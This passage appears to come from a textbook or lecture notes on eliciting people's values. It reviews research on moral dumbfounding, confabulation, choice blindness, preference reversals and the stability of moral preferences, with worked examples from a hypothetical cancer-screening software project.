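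That rate understates how often people who condemn the siblings lack a reason, because about 17 of the 53 had approved of the act and could not have been dumbfounded by it. One in the remaining 36 is still only about 3%. In *Reasons or rationalizations*, published in 2020, McHugh, McGann and colleagues raise a more serious objection. Before the interviews there were four apparent cases, significantly more than zero, and three disappeared after an interviewer pointed out the inconsistency and invited the students to revise their answers. Being questioned in this way also puts social pressure on the students, this time to appear consistent. The woman who gave up her principle may have discovered what she really thought, or she may have wanted to end an awkward conversation as quickly as possible.

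According to the lecture notes, Royzman and colleagues used only one story, so they did not test the original prediction that offensive but harmless stories dumbfound people more than stories in which someone is harmed. Their surveys still count against Haidt's explanation of the verdicts. Students who reported more disgust were more likely to disapprove, but disgust no longer predicted disapproval once the researchers accounted for whether students believed the relationship would suffer. With only 53 students, the surveys could easily have missed a modest effect of disgust.

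### What the interviewers accepted as a reason

The number of people who seem to lack reasons also depends on what the interviewer counts as a reason. In the juice task, the researchers treated students as dumbfounded if they still refused to drink after learning that the cockroach was sterile. Royzman and colleagues object that finding a drink revolting is a good reason not to drink it. They make a similar point about the siblings. Haidt's later work treats purity as a moral concern in its own right, and one of its questionnaires asks whether people should avoid doing disgusting things even if nobody is harmed. A student who thought so had a reason to condemn the siblings, but the interviewer had already told the students that disgust did not make the act wrong.

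"It's just wrong" is harder to classify. Haidt and his colleagues took such statements as signs of dumbfounding. In the 2015 interviews, six of the ten students who added reasons of their own began with something similar, such as "It's immoral". When asked to elaborate, all six gave a rule and said the siblings had broken it. McHugh and colleagues reply that someone who states a rule has only put the intuition into words, not given a reason for it.

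Both sides have a point, because they are asking for different things. The rule that incest is wrong supports the verdict on Julie and Mark but does not explain why incest is wrong. A team collecting values would want both the rule and the reason for it. An engineer who says "we just don't hide test results" has told the team a rule she follows, but they may still need to know its purpose to tell whether it covers results from an abandoned prototype.

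Another reason-based explanation is that people who accept that nobody was hurt still condemn the siblings because the act was likely to cause harm, and they don't think a good outcome excuses the risk. In the 2015 interviews, 12 of the 21 students chose the reason that the act could have harmed the siblings emotionally, making it the most popular reason on the list. Telling these students that no harm was done does not answer their objection. An interviewer would have to show that the siblings had been right to expect no harm, and the story gives no evidence of that.

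### How the measure changes the rate

In *Searching for moral dumbfounding* (2017), McHugh, McGann and colleagues repeated the interviews with 31 people, using a definition of dumbfounding set in advance. Participants were dumbfounded if they admitted having no reason, or if they said something like "it's just wrong" and could not add to it when questioned. By this measure, 22 of the 31 were dumbfounded at least once. The sibling story dumbfounded 18 people, the story about eating human flesh 11, the footbridge dilemma three, and the Heinz dilemma none.

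By the end of the discussion, 20 of the 31 participants still thought that the siblings had done wrong, but only two of them could give a reason that held up under questioning. This may be weaker support for Haidt than it looks, because the interviewer kept challenging participants until they ran out of arguments, with questions such as how there could be anything wrong if nobody was harmed. The questionnaires also had no question about whether participants believed that the siblings were unharmed. Dumbfounded participants spent about a third of the discussion smiling, twice as much as those who gave reasons, and they were silent for longer. They may have been embarrassed at having no reason, or at having to keep disagreeing with the interviewer.

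The researchers then replaced the interviewer with a computer, which showed the same rebuttals to 72 students. The students chose one of three responses: there was nothing wrong with the act, it was wrong and they could give a valid reason, or it was "just wrong". For the sibling story, 75% chose "just wrong". So did 62.5% for the Heinz story, which had dumbfounded nobody in the interviews. McHugh concludes that these rates were unrealistically high. People readily pick such a statement from a list, but in conversation they fall back on it only after a lot of questioning.

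In two more experiments, the researchers changed the third option to "It's wrong but I can't think of a reason". Across the four stories, the rate of dumbfounding fell to 20% among students and 16% among people recruited online. When the researchers also counted people who said they had a reason but then typed something like "it's just wrong", the rates rose to 32% and 24%. The wording of one option therefore greatly affected how many people seemed to have no reasons.

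Even under the stricter wording, some people counted as dumbfounded may have reasons. Participants had to type a reason on the next page only if they said they could give one. The lecture notes suggest that some of those who said they couldn't think of one may simply have been rushing.

### Endorsing a principle and being moved by it

The 2020 experiments tested whether Royzman and colleagues had been too quick to credit people with reasons. McHugh and colleagues give the example of Pat, who doesn't want to go swimming because getting changed and dried is too much effort. His friend then remembers that a surfing competition will make the beach crowded, and Pat agrees that this is another reason not to go. He sincerely endorses this reason, but it played no part in his decision. Similarly, people who tick a box to say that they expect the siblings to suffer may not have thought about suffering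 until they saw the question.

Across three online experiments, 723 participants read the sibling story, gave a verdict and typed a reason for it. They then read the rebuttals and chose one of the three responses. The researchers also asked whether participants endorsed either of the principles that Royzman and colleagues had attributed to people. They measured the harm principle by asking whether participants could believe that the act would do no damage, and the norm principle by asking whether breaking a moral norm for fun is wrong even if nobody gets hurt. The second and third experiments also tested whether participants applied the harm principle elsewhere, by asking them to judge boxing, contact sports such as rugby, and any activity that could have harmful consequences for the two people doing it.

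The table gives the number of people who said that the act was wrong but that they could not think of a reason, out of those who remained after each exclusion.

| People excluded | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 20 of 110 (18%) | 21 of 111 (19%) | 88 of 502 (18%) |
| Everyone who endorsed either principle | 0 of 14 (0%) | 2 of 20 (10%) | 9 of 84 (11%) |
| Only those who also stated the principle in their typed reason | 8 of 52 (15%) | 9 of 61 (15%) | 52 of 294 (18%) |
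| The same, but those relying on the harm principle also had to apply it consistently | Not tested | 10 of 73 (14%) | 69 of 345 (20%) |

The second row follows Royzman and colleagues' method, which removes dumbfounding completely in the first experiment. McHugh and colleagues argue that this method excludes the wrong people. In each experiment, more than half of those who said there was nothing wrong with the siblings' act had endorsed one of the two principles. If endorsing a principle showed that the principle was guiding someone's judgement, these people should have condemned the act.

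This shows that people can endorse a principle without condemning the siblings, but the principle may still influence those who do condemn them. For example, two people may both expect the siblings to regret what they did, but one thinks this makes it wrong while the other thinks adults are entitled to make their own mistakes.

The test with boxing and rugby is too demanding, because few people believe that every activity with a risk of injury is wrong. Only one of the 111 people in the second experiment endorsed the harm principle, stated it and applied it to all three extra cases. But boxers agree to a known risk in a sport with rules and referees, and someone can accept that while thinking that siblings shouldn't risk their relationship. McHugh and colleagues acknowledge that people may hold narrower principles about particular kinds of harm, which their questions would have missed.

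The experiments weaken the claim that dumbfounding comes only from an interviewer's presence, since no interviewer was in the room and 18% or 19% still said they couldn't think of a reason. But participants had just read several rebuttals, and the final question stated that the siblings' behaviour "did not harm anyone" before asking how it could be wrong. People can infer from a written question, as easily as from a spoken one, that they shouldn't mention harm.

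The table also gives some support to Royzman and colleagues. In the third experiment, 88 people said that they could not think of a reason, but the researchers excluded 36 of them for having both stated and endorsed a principle, which left 52. Those 36 had typed a reason at the start, before they read any rebuttals. The same was true of 12 of the 20 people who said they could not think of a reason in the first experiment, and 12 of the 21 in the second. Some had typed only that incest is wrong, which the researchers counted as stating the norm principle. Even so, across the three experiments, nearly half of the people who seemed dumbfounded had earlier given an answer that Royzman and colleagues would accept as a reason.

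### Dumbfounding outside the West

All this evidence came from Western or mostly Western samples. McHugh, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Just wrong?*, ran the computer task with the stricter wording in three other samples. Half of the 42 Chinese students who read all four stories said at least once that an act was wrong but they couldn't think of a reason. So did 49% of 181 Indian participants and 39% of 253 people mainly from the Middle East and North Africa. For the last group, the researchers replaced the two most offensive stories with ones about a family that eats its dead dog and a man who breaks a promise to his dying mother.

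Rates for single stories were lower. The sibling story dumbfounded 17% of the Chinese students and 18% of the Indian participants. Another 123 Chinese students read only the story about eating human flesh, and 38% of them were dumbfounded. All the participants came from universities or had degrees, and many took part in a second language, so the figures are weak evidence of how common dumbfounding is in these countries. However, they make it unlikely that the response is limited to Western students.

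The footbridge dilemma produced the most dumbfounding in both the Indian sample (26%) and the mainly Middle Eastern and North African sample (19%). McHugh and colleagues take this as support for their view that people can be dumbfounded by any kind of act they have learned to call wrong without discussing why. But pushing the man kills him, which is an obvious reason to object, and it is hard to believe that a quarter of the Indian participants could not think of it. They more probably thought of it and felt that the rebuttals had dealt with it, since five people survived.

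McHugh and colleagues would still call these participants dumbfounded, because they apply the term to anyone who keeps a verdict after accepting that their reasons have failed. That definition is reasonable, but a person can lose an argument in this way even if their reasons did lead them to the verdict. If a participant objected to the push because it killed a man, that was the reason, even if they could not say why one death should outweigh five.

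### Pressure and silence in interviews about values

Dumbfounding does seem to happen. At least one man in the 2015 interviews had no reason he could reconcile with his own principles, and in every later experiment that offered "can't think of a reason" as an answer, some people chose it. How often dumbfounding happens is uncertain, because estimates range from zero to 75% depending on the method. Most people who chose that answer did so after someone had argued against the reasons they might have given, and many had given a reason earlier.

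Suppose an interviewer asks the engineer on the cell project why she wants a higher threshold, and she says that needless biopsies hurt healthy people. The interviewer tells her to assume that biopsies are completely safe and that nobody worries while waiting for the result. She still wants the higher threshold but can't say why, so the interviewer records that she has a feeling but no reason. But she may not believe that biopsies could ever be that safe, and may have kept quiet because disputing the assumption seemed unhelpful. Her disbelief matters to the team because the hospital will use the software on patients for whom biopsies are not completely safe.

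People can also give no reasons because nobody asked for them. In January 2016, a committee of the Scottish Parliament took less than a minute to reject a petition to legalise incest between consenting adults, on the grounds that there was no public interest in pursuing it. McHugh and colleagues suggest that a member might have been dumbfounded if pressed for reasons. But the members could equally have had reasons and seen no need to discuss them. Similarly, everyone in a design meeting may agree within seconds that a feature is unacceptable, leaving no reason in the minutes.

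Some of the precautions Royzman and colleagues took would also work in a project. An interviewer can write down people's reasons before challenging any of them, and can ask whether they believe an assumption as well as what follows from it. If someone drops a reason, the interviewer can ask whether they have changed their mind or only thought it no longer counted. Asking the question again some weeks later, in writing and without a manager present, may also help.

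Printed lists of reasons make it easier for people to mention a concern they were reluctant to raise, but they can also lead people to give reasons they didn't have. Like Pat, who agreed about the crowded beach, the engineer may tick "patient anxiety" because it sounds sensible and fits what she already wanted, and the interviewer would then record a reason that had nothing to do with her choice.

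## Unstated principles and invented reasons

Dumbfounded people can tell that they have run out of reasons, and so can an interviewer. Other failures of self-report are easier to miss. A person may judge many cases by a principle she can't state. She may also confabulate, which means sincerely giving a reason that did not produce her judgement or choice.

### Three principles of harm

Before asking whether people can state a principle, a researcher has to show that their judgements follow it. Cushman, Young and Hauser (2006), in *The Role of Conscious Reasoning and Intuition in Moral Judgment*, did this with pairs of cases that differed in a single respect. They tested three principles:

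- Action: causing harm by doing something is worse than causing the same harm by doing nothing.
- Intention: harm that someone intends as a means to a goal is worse than the same harm as a foreseen side effect.
- Contact: harming someone by touching them is worse than doing the same harm without touching them.

Several of the cases were versions of the footbridge dilemma, in which one man dies and five people live. Frank pushes a man off a footbridge, and his body slows a runaway boxcar. Evan drops the man off the bridge by pulling a lever, without touching him. Jeff could pull a lever to stop the man from falling, but doesn't. Dennis pulls a lever that sends the boxcar onto a side track and also drops a man in front of it. Evan needs the man to fall, but Dennis's plan would work without him. Comparing Evan with Frank tests the contact principle, with Jeff the action principle, and with Dennis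 the intention principle.

The 332 participants had volunteered on a Harvard website, and a quarter of them had formally studied moral philosophy. They rated each case on a scale from 1 (forbidden) to 7 (obligatory). The average ratings differed in the predicted direction in all 18 pairs, six for each principle, and the difference was statistically significant in 17. The researchers then showed participants up to five pairs in which their own ratings had followed one of the principles, reminded them which case they had found more permissible, and asked them to justify the difference.

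Two coders classified the 526 usable justifications. They counted a justification as sufficient if the person named a factual difference between the cases that could account for their ratings and at least implied that they had based the ratings on it. Any such difference qualified, but 95% of the sufficient justifications relied on the factor the researchers had varied. The coders also recorded four kinds of problem, and a single justification could have more than one.

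| What the justification contained | Action | Intention | Contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sufficient reason | 81% | 32% | 60% |
| A reason that did not fit the person's own ratings | 6% | 16% | 10% |
| Uncertainty about how to justify the ratings | 5% | 22% | 4% |
| A denial that the cases differed morally | 2% | 17% | 13% |
| A claim to have made a mistake, or a fact that was not in the case | 10% | 29% | 32% |

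It is easy to see that one man pulls a lever and the other does not when comparing Evan with Jeff, and most people accept this as a moral difference. Physical contact is also easy to spot, but participants were less willing to accept it as a moral difference. One wrote that pulling had seemed more passive than pushing, but "that view is hard to justify now". Cushman and colleagues infer that contact had influenced the ratings intuitively. When participants saw the cases side by side, they worked out what had influenced them and sometimes rejected it. Evan's case differs from Dennis's in what the man's death contributes to the plan. The researchers suggest that this is less noticeable than a push, though they call the suggestion speculative.

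A more mundane explanation is that some participants had no principle to state. In five of the six intention pairs, the average ratings differed by half a point or less, while in five of the six action pairs they differed by at least 0.7. Where the average difference is small, more of the people whose ratings fitted the principle may have chosen a slightly different number by chance, and they would struggle to justify it. The researchers allowed for the size of the differences and still found that the principles differed, although they had only 18 pairs to compare. Chance slips should also be equally common for all three principles, but participants claimed a mistake or added a fact after about 9% of the intention and contact pairs they had judged and only 5% of the action pairs.

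The method is better at showing that people cannot state a principle than that they consciously used one, because someone who gives a sufficient reason may have worked it out when asked. Participants also did not have to explain why the difference mattered. Many who said that acting is worse than doing nothing might have been dumbfounded if asked why.

A principle about intention could easily affect a design project. Suppose the team on the cell project considers two ways to free up specialists for patients who probably have cancer. In one, the software holds back healthy patients' results so that fewer of them book appointments. In the other, pathologists read the most worrying slides first, so healthy patients wait longer. Healthy patients wait equally long under both designs, but an engineer objects only to the first. If the interviewer asks why and she says "waiting times", her reason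 doesn't fit her judgements, and the interviewer will notice this only by showing her both designs.

### The comparison with grammar

English speakers say "three old wooden chairs", not "three wooden old chairs", though few could state the rule for ordering adjectives. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls compared people's sense of justice to this kind of knowledge. John Mikhail, a scholar of law and philosophy, later developed the comparison into a psychological theory. He proposed that a single mental mechanism breaks an act down into its causes, intentions and effects, much as the mind breaks down a sentence. It then judges the act by principles the person may be unable to state.

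If everyone has such a mechanism, very different people should make similar judgements. Hauser, Cushman and colleagues (2007) collected a large set of judgements online for *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications*. They found that the judgements fitted the principle of double effect, which is what philosophers call the intention principle, and that the pattern varied little with gender, age, education, ethnicity or religion. This fits Mikhail's theory, but people could also share a pattern because they have learned similar things about harm.

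The comparison does not show whether the mechanism is specifically moral. Cushman and Young (2011) found that the distinctions between acting and not acting, and between means and side effects, also affect non-moral judgements, and they present evidence that the distinctions influence moral judgement through these non-moral ones. For example, people may see Evan as more of a cause of the man's death than Jeff before they consider whether either did wrong. Guglielmo distinguishes the information people use from the process by which they judge, and the pattern does not show whether that process is intuition or deliberation. Cushman and colleagues doubt that there is a single mechanism, because their participants could state some principles much more easily than others.

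Morality also differs from grammar in that people can reject a principle their own judgements follow. If native speakers consistently put "old" before "wooden", that order is correct in their language, whatever they think of the rule. But someone who learns that physical contact makes her judge an act more harshly can decide that it shouldn't. A team that inferred a principle from an engineer's verdicts would still have to ask whether she accepts it before building it into the software.

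### Stockings, detergents and job applicants

The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a shop and asked 52 passers-by which was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the researchers asked whether it could have had an effect, nearly everyone denied it.

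Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argue that people in this situation explain a choice by asking themselves what would plausibly lead someone to make it, rather than by looking back at how they made it. A finer knit is a more plausible reason for preferring a pair of stockings than its place on the table. In another of their experiments, 81 students memorised word pairs such as "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name a detergent. Across eight such pairs, memorising the words raised the frequency of the expected answers (here, the brand Tide) from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students remembered the word pairs, but they hardly ever gave them as a reason. They said instead that their mother used Tide, or that they liked the box.

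If people's explanations come from common knowledge about what causes what, an outsider should be able to guess them. To test this, Nisbett and a colleague asked women to read an application for a job as a counsellor. The researchers varied five details, including whether the applicant was attractive, whether she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk, and whether the reader expected to meet her. The readers judged the applicant and estimated how much each detail had influenced their judgement. Other people, who had not seen the application, guessed what effect such details would have.

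The readers were very accurate about what had influenced their judgements of the applicant's intelligence (a correlation of 0.94 with the true effects), but the outsiders did just as well (0.98). The readers' estimates of what had influenced how much they liked her did not match the true effects (−0.31), and the outsiders' estimates were about as inaccurate. With only five details to compare, the exact correlations mean little. But the readers' answers closely resembled the outsiders' for every judgement, so even a correct explanation may involve no self-observation.

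This theory predicts that professionals will be accurate about the factors their training tells them to use. Nisbett and Wilson cite studies in which clinical psychologists and stockbrokers had at least some idea of how they weighed information. A pathologist may likewise report correctly that the size of a cell's nucleus influenced her. She is much less likely to report that the cell looked normal because the previous one looked very abnormal. Nisbett and Wilson expect people to be especially blind to the effects of order, position and contrast, because these seem like absurd reasons for a judgement. The order of questions in an interview may also affect an engineer's answer, and she would probably not mention it when explaining that answer.

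Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge that some of the shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. Position may also have been only one of several causes, so a shopper who mentioned the fabric was not necessarily wrong. The researchers had also looked for situations in which they expected people to be mistaken, although their own guesses about what would influence people were no better than the participants' reports.

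### Arguing for the opposite view

Choice blindness is the failure to notice that someone has swapped the outcome of your choice for another. In the first experiment on it, people chose the more attractive of two faces, and the researchers sometimes used a card trick to hand them the other photograph. According to *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, participants missed 87% of these swaps at the time, and 70% were still undetected after the experiment.

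Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, applied the idea to moral opinions. They stopped 160 people in a Swedish park and gave them a questionnaire on a clipboard. One group rated 12 general principles, such as whether a society should put its citizens' welfare before their personal integrity. The other group rated 12 topical issues, such as whether governments should be allowed to monitor email on a large scale to fight crime and terrorism. Both groups answered from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree).

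Some of the statements on the first page were on a lightly glued slip of paper. When participants folded the page over the back of the clipboard, the slip stuck there and exposed a new set of statements underneath. A participant who had agreed that governments should be forbidden to monitor email now had her rating beside a statement that they should be permitted to. The researchers asked participants to read aloud and explain three of their answers, two of which the switch had reversed. They also summed up each answer aloud ("so you do agree that...") to make sure participants understood what the rating meant.

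Participants spotted about a third of the reversed principles and almost half of the reversed issues straight away. Even counting participants who said afterwards that something had felt wrong, detection rates did not rise above half. In all, 69% of participants accepted at least one reversal. Three raters who did not know the original answers read transcripts of the explanations and unanimously judged that 53% of participants had argued for the opposite of their original view at least once.

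Indifference to the topics does not fully explain the missed reversals. Unnoticed reversals moved a rating by 4.4 points on average, and participants missed almost a third of the reversals even when their original rating was 1 or 9. Those who said they generally held strong moral opinions were no better at noticing reversals, though politically active people noticed more of them on the topical issues.

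If someone says that governments should forbid surveillance and a few minutes later gives reasons for permitting it, those reasons cannot be what led her to her first answer. She may have been wrong about her own opinion, or she may have changed it without realising when she saw the new statement. If she changed it, the reasons she gave might correctly explain her new opinion. On complicated issues, people can often see merit in arguments on both sides.

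The experiment poses a problem for both Haidt's theory and the view that people reason their way to their opinions. Hall and colleagues note that it supports Haidt's claim that people build arguments after the fact. But if a gut feeling had produced the original answer, the reversed statement should have felt wrong.

### People who notice and say nothing

Researchers have since found choice blindness in other areas, including religious attitudes, which McKay, Hall and colleagues manipulated in three studies (*I once was blind*, 2025). Wu (*Aligning to Illusions*, 2026) tested for it in the kind of rating work that developers use to train chatbots. Fifty people compared pairs of AI answers and chose the better one. On four of each person's 20 trials, Wu then presented the rejected answer as the one they had chosen and asked why they chose it. They objected to only 9% of the 200 swaps. One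 participant chose an answer that linked the name "morning star" for Lucifer to the planet Venus, then praised the accuracy of the other answer, in which Lucifer was itself a planet.

Wu concludes that raters' preferences may be less stable than developers assume. The swaps are weak evidence for this, because they came after the raters had chosen. Nobody swaps the answers in ordinary rating work, and someone who would miss a swap may still have had good reasons for the original choice. The experiment is better evidence about the explanations that some projects collect alongside the choices, since raters wrote them just as fluently for answers they had rejected.

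The 9% may also be too low. The language models that coded the explanations counted a swap as detected only if the participant explicitly objected, but 40% of participants showed some sign of awareness. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, tested whether people notice swaps without mentioning them. They asked 41 people to choose between photographs and swapped eight of the choices. Participants reported 56% of the swaps at the time. After learning about the trick, they looked through all the pairs and identified most of the others, bringing the total to 92%. Their pupils had also widened when the wrong picture appeared, even on trials where they said nothing.

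Ten participants never mentioned a swap during the experiment. Nine of them said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment, and eight said they had explained the picture on the screen as if they had chosen it. They knew that the reasons they gave were not their own, so their explanations were not confabulations. Like the students who stopped mentioning their doubts about Julie and Mark, they were following what they took to be the rules.

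It is uncertain how far this explains the results in the park. Grassi and colleagues gave people five seconds to study each picture before speaking, and after a few swaps participants had good reason to be suspicious. Hall and colleagues used only two reversals, made it easy for participants to correct an answer, and asked them afterwards, with increasingly obvious hints, whether they had noticed anything. Most still showed surprise when they saw the trick. But a paper form is persuasive evidence of what someone has just answered, so participants may have trusted it over their memories.

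### Accuracy without tricks

These experiments support the second premise of the argument from implicit judgement, because they show that people's accounts of their reasons can fail to match what moved them. They do not show how often this happens in ordinary interviews, because the experimenters chose or altered the conditions to mislead participants.

Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, studied self-report without deceiving anyone. In two of their studies, participants made 100 choices between two homes to rent, described by nine attributes such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. They then said how much weight they had given each attribute, and the researchers compared their answers with the weights that best explained their choices. The average correlation was 0.80 in one study, 0.86 in the other, and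 0.57 in a third study, where people chose between films. A group of 147 decision scientists had predicted an average of 0.44 for the choices between homes.

The researchers also showed the choices to other people and paid them according to how accurately they worked out the weights. These observers were less accurate than the participants who had made the choices. Common knowledge and the choices themselves therefore do not fully explain the participants' accuracy, contrary to what Nisbett and Wilson's theory would suggest.

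However, the conditions favoured accurate reports. The researchers had told participants to pay attention to how they were choosing, and every attribute they asked about was an obvious reason to prefer a home. About half the participants in the home studies relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report, though those who used several were also accurate. The studies did not involve moral choices or test whether people would notice an influence like the position of the stockings.

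In the cell project, then, an engineer who has compared many pairs of thresholds, with the false alarms and missed cancers listed for each, can probably say roughly how much weight she gave to each kind of error. We have less reason to trust her if she says the order of the pairs made no difference, or if she explains why a missed cancer bothers her more than a needless biopsy.

### Causes, justifications and values

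A reason can be worth recording even if it played no part in the judgement. Suppose the engineer prefers a high threshold mainly because the interviewer described a needless biopsy just before asking. When he asks why, she says that the hospital shouldn't hurt healthy people. This explanation of her answer is a confabulation, but she may sincerely believe the principle, and may still want the high threshold after the interviewer tells her that describing the biopsy first influenced her answer.

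The cause of a judgement is whatever produced it, which here was mostly the order of the questions. A justification is a consideration that supports the judgement, whether or not the person had it in mind at the time. Harm to healthy people is a justification for a high threshold, even if nobody thought of it until afterwards. The value behind this justification is the engineer's concern for patients' safety, which also guides her when no threshold is involved.

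What causes a moral judgement may not justify it. Some participants in the 2006 study realised that physical contact had influenced them and decided that it should not have. People may also come to accept a cause that they could not state at first. An engineer who sees the two designs for freeing up specialists side by side may recognise that she objects to using patients' waiting as a tool, and be glad to be able to say so.

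Which of these a team should look for depends on its goal. If pathologists label too many doubtful cells as diseased, the team needs to find the cause, and varying the order of the slides or the wording of the instructions would work better than asking the pathologists. If the hospital has to defend its threshold to a patient, it needs a good justification, no matter who thought of it or when. The team needs to know what people value if it is deciding how the software should treat cases that nobody has discussed.

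Interviews may be better at finding values than causes. Nisbett and Wilson accept that people know more than observers do about their own emotions, evaluations and plans, even if they don't know what produced them. The survey in the park is a reason for caution, since many participants sincerely defended the opposite of views they had given minutes earlier. But an interviewer can ask the engineer to apply her reason to a different case, or tell her what may have influenced her and see whether she still agrees with her reason. If she does, patients' safety matters to her, even though she was wrong about what moved her.

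## Hidden values and values formed by the question

An interview can misstate the engineer's view only if she already has one, and people may have no settled view on a question as specific as where to set a threshold.

### Articulated values and basic values

In *Value elicitation: Is there anything in there?* (1991), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff contrasted two assumptions about research participants. The first is that people hold articulated values on every question, so the engineer already has a view on how many false alarms are worth accepting to avoid one missed cancer. The second is that people hold only basic values, such as not hurting patients, and must work out answers to more specific questions from these.

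If the engineer already has an exchange rate, a wording that changes her answer introduces an error. But she may still be working one out, in which case there is no earlier answer to compare hers with, and any wording will bring some considerations to mind before others. *Constructing Preferences From Labile Values* (Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and Slovic, 2012) argues that people cannot know what they want in every possible situation and must construct specific preferences from more basic values.

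A basic value often leaves the specific answer open. Both kinds of error hurt patients, so the engineer could start from not wanting to hurt them and sincerely conclude that the threshold should be either low or high.

Both assumptions can be true of the same person. A pathologist who has dealt with hundreds of doubtful slides probably has a settled view on when to ask a colleague for a second opinion, but she may never have considered what risk score should trigger a biopsy.

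### Choosing one bet and putting a higher price on the other

A constructed preference is one that a person forms in answering a question instead of retrieving it from memory. Much of the evidence for such preferences comes from experiments on gambling. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, offered 173 male students pairs of imaginary bets like this one:

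- The safer bet gives a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1.
- The riskier bet gives a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2.

The two bets are worth almost the same on average ($3.95 and $3.94). The students chose which bet in each pair they would rather play. About an hour later, they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price at which they would sell each one. Someone who prefers the safer bet should ask more for it. But when students had chosen the safer bet, they asked more for the riskier one 83% of the time. When they had chosen the riskier bet, they asked more for the safer one only 6% of the time.

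Students who reversed had reported original preferences as strong as those of students who did not, so indifference doesn't explain the reversals. Lichtenstein and Slovic suggest that people setting a price start with the amount they could win and adjust it downwards, usually by too little, so a $16 prize leads to a high price. A choice between two bets has no such starting point. In a smaller experiment, 14 men played the bets for real money and could reconsider each answer twice. They still put a higher price on the riskier bet in 56% of the cases where they had chosen the safer one.

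As Slovic recounts in *The Construction of Preference* (1995), the economists David Grether and Charles Plott listed 13 possible flaws in the psychologists' work, including that psychologists had run the experiments. They designed their own study to deal with these flaws, but the reversals persisted. Later researchers eliminated the reversals in markets where people traded repeatedly, got feedback and lost a lot of money if they were inconsistent. People may have discovered in these markets what they wanted all along, or they may only have learned to give answers that nobody could exploit.

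Someone whose answers reverse may still have had a preference to begin with. The students may have preferred the safer bet and been bad at setting prices. In a later study that Slovic describes, nearly two-thirds of reversals came from people pricing the riskier bet above what they would accept for it in a direct choice. But choices have distortions of their own, so they aren't necessarily a better guide than prices.

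For example, researchers asked people to choose between two road safety programmes, and 67% chose the one that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other people saw the same programmes with one figure missing and filled in a number that made the two equally attractive. Their answers implied that only 4% would have chosen the programme that saved more lives. Slovic explains that choosing favours whatever people consider most important, partly because it gives them a good reason for their choice, whereas filling in a figure makes them consider how much of one thing is worth how much of another.

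The same could happen in the cell project. If the interviewer shows the engineer two thresholds and asks which is better, she may pick the lower one because it catches more cancers. If he asks how many false alarms would be as bad as one missed cancer, her number may imply that the higher threshold is better. The team could ask both questions in the same afternoon and have no way of telling which answer reflected her values.

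### The same patients, up to twenty times

People may have firmer views on moral questions, such as who should live, than on bets. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, tested this with the kind of question that AI researchers use to train systems on people's values. Participants decided which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. They answered 60 such questions in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks, and six of the questions appeared in every session. The researchers swapped the patients' positions and reordered the details to make the repeats harder to notice.

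The larger of two studies analysed responses from 52 people, who saw each repeated pair of patients twice per session. In three of the pairs, nearly everyone favoured the same patient, and individuals gave their usual answer at least 99% of the time. The other three pairs were controversial. In one of them, patient A would gain 10 years of life, had waited five years for a kidney, had one elderly dependant and was underweight. Patient B would gain 20 years, had waited three years, had no dependants and was obese. Participants chose A 53% of the time.

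On the three controversial pairs, people departed from their own usual answer 12% to 14% of the time on average. Some people always gave the same answer on these pairs, while others split their answers evenly. Given that variation, two answers by the same person to the same controversial question would differ roughly one time in five, so answers would look less steady to someone who asked only twice. Only five of the 52 people gave the same answer every time on all six pairs.

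The changes do not seem to come from carelessness. Participants had to confirm each choice, and they went back to change it less than 2% of the time. They also took longer when they gave an answer other than their usual one. For the pair above, unusual answers took 13.7 seconds on average, compared with 9.1 seconds for usual ones. Across people, slower answers were only weakly correlated with lower stability (−0.16).

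The researchers used each person's answers to estimate how much weight they gave to details such as years of life and waiting time, then added up the weights to give each patient a score. The closer the two patients' scores, the more often the person's answer changed (a correlation of 0.43 between the gap in scores and stability). The number of details that differed was a poorer guide, since people hardly ever changed their answers on one of the pairs that differed in all five. The researchers estimated the weights partly from the repeated answers, which may have inflated the correlation. They also didn't ask participants how difficult they found the pairs, so the result doesn't show whether answers changed more often when a choice felt difficult.

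Boerstler and colleagues also trained a separate statistical model on each session and compared the models' predictions for new pairs of patients. Models of the same person on different days agreed about 80% of the time. Models of different people, each trained on all of one person's sessions, agreed about 73% of the time. The small gap is a misleading measure of how much more people agree with themselves than with strangers, because models trained on a single session are less precise. Even a simulated person who followed one rule perfectly would have scored only 89% on the same-person comparison.

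The results fit a mixture of settled and unsettled views. Participants had firm views on many pairs of patients, but their answers wavered when the considerations were nearly balanced. Answers about these close cases are the most informative for training a system, because they show where a person's preference switches from one patient to the other. They are also the least reliable if a team asks about each pair only once.

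### What a coin flip can mean

Most surveys of this kind force people to choose. In *Indecision Modeling* (McElfresh, Chan and colleagues, 2020), 62 people answered 15 questions about which patient should get a kidney, and could flip a coin instead of picking one. They chose the coin flip in 275 of 930 answers (30%). Another 60 people had to pick a patient.

Many people who flip a coin seem to have a leaning but prefer not to act on it. Among those who had to choose, 83% of answers went to the more popular patient. If the people who would have flipped a coin had no leaning, their answers should have split evenly, and the figure would have been 77%. Assuming that the two groups were otherwise alike, these people seem to have chosen the more popular patient about seven times in ten.

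People may have had various reasons for flipping a coin instead of choosing a patient. In a second study of 132 people, 26 never flipped a coin. The researchers compared several explanations of when the others did, but none fitted everyone. The best explanation for some people was that the patients seemed about equally deserving, and for others that both patients had strong claims, even if one claim was stronger. McElfresh and colleagues also cite psychological research in which people facing moral choices did not want to "play god".

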